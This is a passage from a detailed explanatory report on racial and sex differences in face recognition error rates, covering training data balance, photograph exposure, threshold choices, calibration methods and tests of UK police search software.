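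Photographs may be labeled with the wrong person's name more often in some racial groups than in others. MS-Celeb-1M supplied only about 2,000 Indians and 5,000 Asians, so Wang and Deng found the rest through Google and cleaned the results with software and by hand. They don't report how common labeling errors are in each group. If the downloaded photographs have more of these errors, a set with equal numbers of people from each group still has less usable data on Asians and Indians, which would account for part of the remaining gap.

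The test set has its own gender imbalance. Kolla and Savadamuthu estimated that women make up only 1.6% of RFW's African subset, compared with 26% to 32% of the other three. Wang and colleagues had reported similar proportions of women in every group, but they measured them with Face++. If the later estimate is right, RFW provides almost no evidence about African women, who belong to two groups with high error rates in many tests, and it compares African men with mixed groups of men and women, which probably makes the African results look better than they should.

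### What accuracy on chosen pairs can hide

The accuracy figures for each race use a threshold chosen to suit that race, so they leave out errors that a common threshold would cause. Kolla and Savadamuthu also tested all four groups together with a common threshold, which allows a rough estimate of those errors. With no African faces in the training set, average accuracy was 91.7% with separate thresholds and 86.6% with a common one, a loss of about 5 points. With the balanced set the loss was only 0.3 points, so balancing helped more than the accuracy figures for each race suggest. But the loss was also 0.3 points with MS1MV3, which is mostly Caucasian.

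They also worked out the similarity threshold at which each group would have a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The balanced network's thresholds were similar across the four groups. The MS1MV3 network's threshold was lower for Caucasian faces than for the others, so a common threshold would give the other groups more false matches. This is the best evidence in these experiments that balancing by race reduces the gap in false matches, which is the largest gap in NIST's tests. However, they show the thresholds only in a bar chart, and thresholds that look similar can still produce very different rates when false matches are rare.

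RFW's difficult pairs can't show how large the remaining difference is. Each group has about 3,000 impostor pairs, chosen because they look alike. If errors were split evenly between false matches and missed matches, a network with 95% accuracy would falsely match about 150 of the 3,000, or one in 20. Its performance on those pairs is a poor guide to how it would perform in a system that falsely matches one random pair in 100,000.

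The full test set would allow a much better experiment, since it has about 50 million impostor pairs per group. At a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, each group would have around 1,500 false matches. A researcher could set one threshold for all four groups and compare their false match counts before and after balancing, but none of these studies reports that comparison.

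## How much of the gap comes from the photographs rather than the model?

Photographs seem to cause much of the gap in false non-matches, but they explain much less of the gap in false matches.

In NIST's 2019 tests, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates of any racial group in standardised police mugshots. But in the lower-quality photographs that border staff take, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates. NIST ran the same algorithms on both collections, so a general weakness at matching Black faces can't explain both results.

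However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the two collections show different people. Travellers born in Africa or the Caribbean may differ from Black Americans in more than how they were photographed. The time between photographs may also matter, as Grother and colleagues warned about the mugshots.

### What poor exposure does to a similarity score

A photograph loses details that distinguish one face from another when it is underexposed or overexposed. Too little light turns the darker parts of a face nearly the same black, and too much turns the brighter parts white. Dark skin is harder to expose well because it requires more dynamic range, the span of tones from dark to light that a camera can record at once. NIST warns that poor photography, such as inadequate light, can by itself produce a demographic effect in false non-matches.

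*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 American mugshots on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The average was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. Brightness also varied more across photographs of Black people than across those of white people.

Exposure affects similarity scores in two ways. Two photographs with the same exposure fault get a higher score than they should. In one example, photographs of two different people scored 0.005 when well exposed and 0.339 when under-exposed. The score drops if one photograph is much brighter than the other, even when both show the same person. Photographs of Black men had the widest range of brightness, and scores for two photographs of the same man fell sharply when they differed a lot in brightness.

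Balancing the brightness of photographs narrows the racial gap on genuine pairs. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) compared the genuine scores of white and Black American women before and after balancing. Scores improved for both groups. Matching the median brightness reduced the distance between the two groups' scores by up to 47%, and matching the whole distribution reduced it by up to 58%.

Camera angle can have a similar effect. A fixed camera photographs tall people from below and short people from above, so a system may perform differently on women and men simply because their average heights differ.

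### One algorithm with eleven cameras

The US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial face recognition systems on volunteers, in conditions that imitate a busy, unstaffed checkpoint. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) analysed 11 systems from the 2018 test, which had 363 volunteers. The researchers used face photographs taken in controlled conditions to calculate how much light each volunteer's skin reflected.

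Volunteers with darker skin took longer to get through and had lower genuine scores. According to a summary in *SELM* (2021), skin reflectance predicted performance significantly better than self-reported race did.

The researchers used the same matching algorithm for the photographs from all 11 camera systems, but the effect of skin tone differed from system to system. The algorithm's training data can't explain that difference.

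Larger tests gave similar results. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) examined 148 combinations of camera and algorithm, with 422 volunteers in 2019 and 560 in 2020. For each combination, they started with eight possible influences on genuine scores, including age, height, glasses and handedness, and kept those that improved the statistical model. Skin lightness remained in 61% of the models and race in only 6%. Every model that included race also included lightness. Scores were lower for people who wore glasses or were unusually tall. Sirotin (2022) later reported skin tone effects in 85 of 158 combinations.

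The result for lightness doesn't prove that the camera is responsible, because a network trained on few dark-skinned people might also give them lower scores. Lightness is also a more precise measure than race. Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* reports that many volunteers who identified as Black had skin as light as a typical white volunteer's. The variation between cameras in the 2018 test is better evidence, since it appeared with a single algorithm.

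Lower scores don't always cause errors. The worst system in these tests was 10% less accurate for people with dark skin, and the other systems had smaller gaps, so an effect of skin tone on scores may cause few extra errors.

The DHS tests also help explain the gap between women and men. Men had higher genuine scores in 46% of the models when the system compared a new photograph with one from an earlier day. The effect appeared less than half as often when the volunteers' reference photographs were high-quality and taken the same day, possibly because women's hair and makeup change more from day to day.

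### When either a better photograph or better software would do

A later DHS test shows why it can be impossible to tell how much of a gap comes from the photographs and how much from the software. *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which 624 volunteers used two airport-style kiosks that were already in limited use. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, and the other failed to get one of 44.

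Skin tone had a large effect on the worse kiosk's failure rate. With age, glasses and head coverings held constant, the researchers estimated rates of 8.0% for the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45% for the lightest.

The kiosk found faces with an old method from OpenCV, a free software library. To check whether this method was the cause, Cook and colleagues ran three free face detectors on two sets of photographs, one from the better kiosk and one from an enrolment station where staff had people remove glasses and hats and face the camera in front of a grey background. The table shows how often each detector failed to find the face.

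| Face detector | Kiosk photographs | Enrolment photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, older method | 8.36% | 0.32% |
| Dlib | 4.02% | 0% |
| Newer neural network | 0% | 0% |

On the kiosk photographs, the older OpenCV method had an estimated failure rate of 24.3% for the darkest skin and 0.28% for the lightest. Better photographs almost eliminated its failures, and so did using the neural network on the kiosk photographs instead. Either change alone would have removed nearly the whole gap, so it makes no sense to attribute a specific percentage of it to the photographs.

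Dlib's failures depended more on height, with an estimated failure rate of 22.8% for the tallest volunteers and 0.02% for the shortest. A developer who tested only the enrolment photographs would have seen neither problem.

### Giving women and men equally visible faces

Researchers can test whether the photographs contribute to the gap by keeping a trained network unchanged and selecting test photographs that are alike in some respect. If the gap disappears, the network's training can't be the whole explanation.

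Hair may well explain the error gap between women and men. In mugshots cropped for face recognition, the face usually fills 25% to 45% of the picture for women and 45% to 70% for men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes how Albiero and others hid the areas of the picture where women's faces rarely appear, then paired each woman's photograph with a man's that had a similar area of visible face. They used ArcFace, a network trained mostly on photographs of men.

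After this, women's false non-match rate was the same as men's or slightly lower, among both Black and white people. In a set of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Women still had more false matches. The same team also balanced photographs for face width, variation in face height and the ratio of the two, but none of these changed the gap noticeably.

*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* also accounted for beards and baldness. About 70% of the white men's mugshots and 90% of the Black men's showed facial hair. The researchers removed all photographs of bald people and of men with facial hair. They then matched each remaining photograph of a woman with one of a man whose hair covered almost the same part of the picture.

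The table gives the distance, measured as d-prime, between women's and men's scores before and after this selection. A lower value is better here because d-prime is comparing the two groups' scores rather than genuine scores with impostor scores.

| Network and mugshots | Impostor pairs, before | Impostor pairs, after | Genuine pairs, before | Genuine pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, white people | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
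| ArcFace, Black people | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Sex-balanced training, white people | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Sex-balanced training, Black people | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Changing the test photographs almost eliminated the gap on genuine pairs for every network tested. Training on equal numbers of women and men did not consistently help.

The results for genuine pairs rest on very few photographs, though. Only 684 of 10,941 photographs of white women remained, and they showed 481 women, so most women had only one. To test whether chance could explain the results, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. With ArcFace, the gap on genuine pairs varied so much between these subsets that the balanced result was only 1.6 standard deviations below their average for white people and 2.1 for Black people, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not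 rule it out.

The impostor result for Black people is far more secure, at about 20 standard deviations below the average. The effect is also large in practice. In the earlier example with normal curves, reducing the shift from 0.51 to 0.13 standard deviations would lower women's false matches from about 7.6 times men's to about 1.7 times. For white people, the same calculation gives a fall from about 2.8 times to 2.1.

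But better photography wouldn't produce this improvement. A false match between two men is less likely when only one of them has a beard. Removing the bearded men takes that advantage away, so some of the narrowing may have come from the remaining men looking more alike rather than from women becoming easier to tell apart. The experiment points to a likely cause of the gap, but not one an airport could do much about.

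### The same idea on celebrity photographs

Visible face area explains less of the gap outside mugshots. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, built a test set of 177,227 celebrity photographs. They excluded photographs with poor quality, extreme brightness or a turned head, and cleaned up wrong identity labels. They then selected pairs with nearly the same visible face area.

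This reduced the gap between women and men on genuine pairs by an average of 24% across four racial groups and two networks. The table gives the gap in d-prime for ArcFace.

| Group | Before balancing face area | After balancing | After also removing men with facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Black | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Indian | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| White | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

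Balancing face area halved the gap for Asian people but barely changed it for Indian people. Removing men with facial hair then widened the gap for every group, and for Black and Indian people it ended up much larger than it was originally. In the mugshot experiment, by contrast, the gap on genuine pairs nearly vanished after researchers removed bearded men.

The small number of people may partly explain the conflict. The full test set included only 188 Black women, 251 Indian women and 244 Indian men, and removing bearded men left even fewer people. Celebrity photographs also vary more in makeup, expression and retouching than mugshots do. Until someone repeats the experiment on a larger set, the claim that hair explains nearly all of the gap on genuine pairs applies only to mugshots and similar portraits.

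For impostor pairs, balancing face area reduced the gap by 27% for Black people but increased it by 88% for white people and 152% for Indian people. The increases are large only as percentages, because the original gaps were tiny. For white people, the ArcFace gap rose from 0.02 to 0.04.

Wu and Bowyer also compared networks on a harder selection of these photographs, with 90 people from each of eight groups and the same threshold for everyone. The best measure of what training contributes is a comparison of two ArcFace networks with the same 100-layer design, one trained on MS1MV2 and the other on the larger Glint-360K collection.

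Training on MS1MV2 gave a false non-match rate of 18.4% for Asian women and 2.9% for white men. Training on Glint-360K gave rates of 10.0% and 1.2%. The test photographs were identical, so the change in training data cut the gap from 15.6 percentage points to 8.8, but the ratio of the two rates rose from 6.4 to 8.2. With Glint-360K, the larger training set, Black women and Indian women did as well as men of the same group, or slightly better.

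The photographs could still account for some of the remaining gap. To make the test harder, the researchers chose photographs below the median quality for each group, and those medians may have differed between groups. But the photographs can't account for the whole original gap, because a new training set nearly halved it.

### False matches in good photographs

NIST found large gaps in false matches even in high-quality portraits, and the mugshot study of brightness shows how little correct exposure would help.

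Wu and colleagues set one threshold for everyone, at which white men had a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. They sorted the photographs by brightness and counted the middle 70% as well exposed and the darkest and brightest 5% as badly exposed. The table gives ArcFace's false matches per 100,000 impostor pairs. The figures for all pairs are averages of the published rates, weighted by the number of pairs.

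| Group | All pairs | Both well exposed | Both badly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 10 | 10 | 26 (too bright) |
| White women | 41 | 36 | 101 (too bright) |
| Black men | 36 | 37 | 46 (too dark) |
| Black women | 327 | 327 | 519 (too dark) |

Bad exposure increases false matches, and among white people it nearly tripled them. But limiting the comparison to well-exposed photographs leaves Black women's false match rate unchanged, at about 34 times the rate for white men. The rate stays the same because pairs with one dark and one bright photograph have fewer false matches than well-exposed pairs, which offsets the extra false matches from pairs in which both photographs are too dark.

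The exposure categories depend on the brightness of the skin in the picture, so a correctly exposed photograph of someone with very dark skin can count as under-exposed. A study that measured skin tone separately could distinguish dark skin from under-exposure.

On the same well-exposed pairs, a commercial algorithm falsely matched Black women 2.7 times as often as white men, compared with 34 times for ArcFace. It falsely matched Black men only about a third as often as white men. Most of ArcFace's gap must therefore depend on the software.

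Wu and Bowyer compared celebrity photographs selected for quality with randomly chosen ones from the same source, setting the match threshold by white men's false match rate. The better photographs reduced false matches by 40% for Asian women but by only 4% for Black women.

Dark skin doesn't seem to cause false matches by itself either. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Krishnapriya and others tested this using mugshots of Black men. If darker skin caused false matches, the pairs that the software scored as most similar should have had darker skin than ordinary pairs. They didn't, according to human raters. The result was the same after the researchers corrected each photograph's colours using its grey background. Because the test included only Black men, it can't rule out an effect among women, but it counts against skin tone as a general explanation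 for false matches.

### Do quality scores still predict failures?

Some systems give each photograph a quality score and require a new one if the score is too low. NIST tests these scores by discarding the lowest-scoring photographs and checking how far the false non-match rate falls. If the scores predict failures well, the rate should fall steeply.

Such quality scores were never meant to prevent many false matches. NIST researchers, quoted in Wayman (2021), wrote that predicting false positives from quality was "less feasible" because they should result only from similarity between two people's faces. The exposure results show that similarity isn't quite the only cause, but most of the racial gap in false matches in those results was unrelated to exposure.

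Quality scores now seem to be less useful for false non-matches as well. DHS researchers tested OFIQ, a free reference implementation of an international standard, with 16 commercial face recognition systems. According to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*, the systems accurately matched photographs that OFIQ had rated very poor, and rejecting low-scoring photographs didn't substantially reduce errors. Singal's *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (September 2026) reported that tests by NIST, DHS and the UN refugee agency all showed that poor scores don't always predict failures.

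Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* reports that quality algorithms are gradually getting better at predicting failures in NIST's evaluations, so a decline in those algorithms probably doesn't explain the DHS results. It is more likely that recent recognition algorithms can match photographs on which older ones failed. If so, poor photographs should cause fewer false non-matches than they did in 2019, and the gap in percentage points should shrink as a result. How well a network matches poor photographs probably depends partly on whether it trained on similar ones, so more varied training data could reduce a gap that photographs cause.

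A quality check can also create its own gap. If a kiosk rejects dark photographs that its algorithm could have matched, people with dark skin have to try again. Sirotin and Vemury listed the relationship between quality scores and demographics as an open question in 2021. An operator can check for this by comparing how often the kiosk rejects each group's photographs with how often the algorithm would have failed on them.

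## Can a different threshold close the gap?

Raising the threshold is the quickest way to reduce a gap in false matches, because an operator can do it without retraining the network or buying new software. A high enough threshold removes nearly all false matches for every group. But it also makes the system miss more true matches, and the ratio of false match rates between groups often stays the same or grows.

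### One higher threshold for everyone

Operators usually choose a threshold to reach a target false positive rate. According to NIST, the target may reflect a security policy or a limit on how many candidates human reviewers can check. The system will meet the target only for people like those on whom the operator measured the false positive rate.

In an example from Grother and colleagues, a threshold produces the target false match rate of 1 in 5,000 for group X but a rate of 1 in 1,000 for group Y. The operator can raise the threshold until group Y's rate falls to 1 in 5,000.

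The table gives rough numbers for this example. This assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that group Y's scores are higher than group X's by the same amount for genuine and impostor pairs, and that group X's genuine scores average six standard deviations above its impostor scores.

| Threshold | False match rate, X | False match rate, Y | False non-match rate, X | False non-match rate, Y |
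|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Higher for everyone | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Higher for Y only | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Raising the threshold for everyone cuts group Y's false matches by four-fifths and group X's by a slightly larger share, so the ratio of Y's rate to X's rises from 5 to 6. The difference between the two rates still falls, from 80 false matches per 100,000 comparisons to about 17. However, false non-matches more than triple in both groups.

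Someone in group Y who worries about a false accusation is much better off with the higher threshold, even though the ratio is worse. But in a police search, the extra false non-matches leave more suspects unidentified.

### A separate threshold for each group

The last row of the table gives both groups the same error rates. Krishnapriya and others at the Florida Institute of Technology proposed group-specific thresholds of this kind in 2019, after finding that Black and white Americans had different false match rates at a common threshold.

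This result depends on the example's assumption that group Y's genuine scores are higher too. If they were the same as group X's, group Y would have a false non-match rate of 2.2% at its own threshold, about three times group X's. The network would be worse at separating genuine pairs from impostor pairs in group Y, and changing the threshold would only reduce one type of error by increasing the other.

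NIST's main practical objection is that the system has to know which group each person belongs to. Software could guess the group, but it would make mistakes, possibly more on some groups than on others. A passport gate could read the traveller's sex and nationality from the document, but an impostor carries someone else's document and can choose one that gets a lower threshold.

If the system guesses a person's group from their appearance, impostors could also exploit that. An impostor from group Y might change their hair or makeup enough for the system to put them in group X. The system would then apply the lower threshold, and their chance of a false match would go back up to 1 in 1,000.

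Separate thresholds also raise a legal problem because they deliberately treat people differently by race or sex. American courts apply their strictest test to government decisions that classify people by race. In a close parallel, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 has no general defence for direct race discrimination, even when the motive is good, but an organisation can sometimes justify a uniform rule that happens to affect one group more.

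A uniform threshold isn't legally safe either. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex.

### Calibration without group labels

Salvador and colleagues published a method called FairCal in 2022 that aims to get the benefit of group thresholds without labelling anyone's group. It converts each similarity score into an estimated probability that the two photos match, and the conversion depends on what the faces' embeddings are like. The steps are:

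1. Take a set of photographs of known people and sort their embeddings into clusters (for example, 100) so that similar embeddings are together. Nobody tells the software what the clusters represent, though some may consist mostly of people of one sex and ethnicity.
2. For each cluster, collect the pairs in which at least one photo belongs to it, and fit a curve that gives the probability of a genuine pair at each similarity score.
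3. For a new pair, find the cluster of each photo and read a probability from each cluster's curve. Average the two, giving more weight to the cluster with more pairs.
4. Apply one threshold to the resulting probability.

Suppose a similarity score of 0.5 means a 99% chance of a match in one cluster but only 90% in another, where images of different people tend to get high scores. With a probability threshold of 95%, the system accepts a pair with that score in the first cluster and rejects it in the second, so each cluster effectively has its own similarity threshold.

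Salvador and colleagues tested FairCal on RFW, the set of difficult pairs used in the race experiments, and on another set balanced by race and sex. FairCal reduced the differences in false positive rates between groups and improved overall accuracy. Accuracy can rise because a common threshold is too low for some clusters and too high for others, and calibration corrects both.

However, the calibration tests used overall false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, more than 30 times as high as the 3 in 100,000 at which NIST sets thresholds for its false match tables. To calibrate at NIST's rate, an operator would need hundreds of thousands of impostor pairs in each cluster, from people similar to those the system will be used on. Calibration also can't help the network tell people apart within a cluster. If two strangers scored higher than a genuine pair in the same cluster, they will still get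 a higher probability of being a match.

Search algorithms that rescale each score using the rest of the database may already make a correction of this kind.

### A threshold test on the British police's search tool

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which contains about 19 million photographs of people in custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. The photographs they try to match usually come from CCTV, phones, doorbells or social media.

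The test appears in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025. The laboratory (NPL) tested version 5.5 of the Cognitec software. It photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies that supply actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. These included roughly 30,000 of each sex from each of three ethnic groups: Asian, Black and white. In Britain, "Asian" mostly means South Asian.

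The table gives false positive identification rates, from searches for people who weren't in the database.

| Threshold | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
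| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 lowers the rate for Black women from 72% to 10% and shrinks the gap between Black and white women from 57 percentage points to 10. But the ratio between their rates rises from 5 to about 100. NPL likewise notes that applying a threshold reduces false positives for all groups while increasing the relative imbalance between them.

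The 100-fold ratio is very uncertain. The rate for all white people at a threshold of 0.80 is 0.04%, with a standard error just as large, which suggests that it comes from a single false positive. The finding that Black and Asian people had far more false positives than white people is much more certain.

The real database also differs in makeup from the test database. If its photographs follow the arrest figures that NPL cites for 2020 to 2022, Black women make up about 1% of it and white men about 69%. It would contain about 6 times as many photographs of Black women as the test database and over 400 times as many of white men. White men would have far more chances of a false match than in the test, so the gap in real searches could be much smaller at the same threshold.

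At a threshold of 0.90, the test produced no false positives, but a gap appeared in missed matches. For people who were in the database, the next table shows how often the software failed to return the right person among its top two candidates above the threshold.

| Threshold | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
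| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 3.1% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 17.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% |

Black men had few false positives at 0.80, but they had the most missed matches at 0.90. So the threshold determines both which kind of error is common and which group has the most errors.

Results are similarly mixed for a live face recognition system used by Essex Police. According to the force's *LFR understanding the results* (2026), two studies found no evidence that the system falsely identified some groups more than others, but both found differences between groups in how often it identified people correctly.

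On these test photographs, a threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise. Only Black women had a false positive rate above 0.4%, and the system missed no more than 5% of matches in any group.

### Why the police reversed a higher threshold

British police had already tried a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to raise the threshold enough to significantly reduce the bias. It reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

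According to the council's documents, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. In them, the council accepted that the change significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but described the results as "of limited benefit" to investigators.

This is a much larger loss than NPL's test would suggest. In that test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 reduced correct identifications by only 2.4 percentage points. One reason for the difference is probably that NPL's photographs were in focus and mostly taken face-on, while a blurred CCTV image may get a low score even when the right person is in the database. NPL warned that the threshold might need adjusting for photographs of different quality.

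Some of the lost leads must also have been wrong. The 56% and 14% count every potential match, right or wrong, so they don't show how many correct identifications the police gave up. To weigh the two thresholds, the police would need to know how many of the lost matches turned out to be correct, and how many innocent people officers investigated because of the wrong ones.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. According to the Home Office's summary, however, the chance of finding the right person is over 99% at the police's operational setting. In NPL's test, the software reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the police use a threshold in that range. At those thresholds, at least 10% of searches for absent Black women gave a false positive.

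Regulators and elected officials objected to how the police and the Home Office had handled the problem. The Information Commissioner's Office said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Two police and crime commissioners, speaking for their association, the APCC, concluded that the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

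The Home Office's main defence was that people check every result. A trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigating officer reviews any match, and police must find other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained.

Human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers make mistakes or skip steps. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people's ability to compare faces varies widely and is often poor, and that their accuracy can depend on their own demographic group and that of the person in the photograph.

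The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and its report came out in November 2026. The Guardian covered it on 12 November, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings. Some investigators didn't know that a search result was only intelligence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Some didn't make enough enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred photographs and photographs of several faces.

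The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A week earlier, the government had announced an independent watchdog and new laws on police face recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

### Searches that always return a list

When police set no threshold and always get a fixed number of candidates, the gap in false positive rates disappears. But some groups may still appear on the lists more often than others, and police may investigate the people listed.

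NPL tested this by looking at who ranked first in searches for people who weren't in the database. The table shows NPL's percentages as people per 1,000 searches, assuming equal numbers of searches for each group.

| Person wrongly ranked first | No threshold | Threshold of 0.70 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 200 | 126 | 37% |
| Asian men | 190 | 65 | 66% |
| Asian women | 170 | 68 | 60% |
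| White women | 170 | 27 | 84% |
| Black men | 150 | 41 | 73% |
| White men | 130 | 14 | 89% |

With no threshold, Black women were wrongly ranked first about 1.5 times as often as white men. With a threshold of 0.70, that ratio rose to about 9, even though the threshold reduced wrong results for every group. A police force that removed the threshold to make its searches fairer would lower the ratio but put many more innocent people at the top of its lists.

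Who is wrongly matched also depends on whom police search for. If police search for each group in proportion to its arrests and use no threshold, white men make up 47% of the people wrongly ranked first, and Black women 4%. NPL concluded that the mix of people in the search photographs can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias.

### A different algorithm on the same photographs

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and almost the same database (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). The highest impostor score was 3051 and the lowest genuine score was 3981, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group.

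The comparison is more informative at lower thresholds, where both algorithms make mistakes. The table gives false positive identification rates at settings where the two algorithms' overall rates are fairly close.

| Algorithm and threshold | Everyone | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
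| Idemia, 2212 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Idemia, 1860 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 12.6% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 7.8% |

In the last two rows, the highest rate is 24 times the lowest with Cognitec's algorithm and about twice the lowest with Idemia's. Changing Cognitec's threshold could not have achieved a ratio of about two without also removing nearly all the false positives, because the algorithm's impostor scores are much higher for some groups than for others.

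The police might have got some of this improvement by updating their existing software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, version 5.9 was already available, and Cognitec says upgrades since 5.5 have greatly reduced bias. NPL tested only the version in use.

Idemia's perfect result probably won't carry over fully to police work. The test included only 60 Black women, so the algorithm could have a false positive rate of two or three in 1,000 for them without producing one in the test. The real database is about 100 times larger, which gives strangers many more chances to score above 3051, and poor CCTV images will push some genuine scores below 3981. Scores for strangers and genuine matches could then overlap, and the police would again have to choose between false positives and missed matches.

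Outside the error-free range, some differences between groups return. At a threshold of 7727, Idemia's algorithm missed 9.8% of true matches for Black women and 1.7% for Asian men. At a threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by sex and ethnicity weren't statistically significant.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that settings will be recommended based on NPL's results and other evidence. It also says the police can change them nationally as a matter of operational policy, so forces that want more leads could again press for a lower threshold.

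## Do architecture and training objective matter more than the data?

Cognitec's and Idemia's algorithms had very different error gaps on the same photographs, so the companies must have built their software differently. They may have trained on different faces, but they may also have used different architectures (arrangements of a network's layers) or training objectives.

The evidence that the training objective matters more than the data is fairly good. In experiments on race that varied both the loss function and the mix of faces, changing the loss function narrowed the error gap more. The evidence that architecture matters more than the data is weaker, because the main study of architecture never varied the mix of faces.

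### How a loss function can narrow a gap on unchanged data

During training, the network keeps a reference direction for each person in the training set. For every photograph, it compares the angle to that person's reference with the angles to everyone else's. ArcFace's loss function adds a margin to the first of these angles, so the loss is low only if the photograph is closer to its own person than to anyone else by more than the margin. With just one other person, the loss is

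loss = ln(1 + e^(s × (cos(angle to other person) − cos(angle to own person + margin))))

where s is a fixed scale, often about 60.

Suppose a photograph is 40° from the person it shows and 60° from another person. With a margin of 0.3 radians (17°), ArcFace increases the first angle to 57°, and the loss is only 0.08. With a margin of 0.5 radians (29°), the angle becomes 69° and the loss is about 8, so the network adjusts much more to tell the two people apart. A developer can therefore make the network adjust more for one group by giving that group a larger margin.

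### A separate margin for each race

Wang and Deng used this idea for the loss function mentioned earlier, which adapts to each race. They first measured angles in a network trained with ArcFace's loss on CASIA-WebFace. On the RFW photographs, the average angle between a person and the most similar other person was 66° for Caucasians, 60° for Indians, 59° for Africans and 56° for Asians. Photographs of the same person were about equally close together in all four groups, so the network's main problem was that it placed different people too close together.

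They then chose the margins as follows:

1. They trained a trial network on unbalanced data. For each non-Caucasian group, they tried margins from 0.3 to 0.6, training briefly after each change.
2. After each change, they measured how far the group still differed from Caucasians, both in the distance between different people and in the distance between photographs of one person. A change scored well if it reduced the total difference.
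3. A small second network learned from these scores whether to raise, lower or keep a margin, given the group, its current margin and its remaining difference from Caucasians.
4. They trained the final recognition network with the Caucasian margin fixed at 0.3, while the second network kept adjusting the other three.

This requires a race label for everyone in the training set. But the finished system doesn't need race labels, which avoids the main practical problem with separate thresholds.

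The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest error rates on RFW, in percentage points. The first row uses sets of 12,000 people, in which the Caucasian share fell from 70% to 40%. The other rows compare BUPT-Globalface with BUPT-Balancedface. CosFace is a loss function similar to ArcFace's, but it subtracts the margin from the cosine of the angle.

| Starting loss function | Original data and loss | More balanced data only | Adaptive margins only | Both |
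|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 12,000 people | 7.70 | 5.50 | 3.20 | 1.48 |
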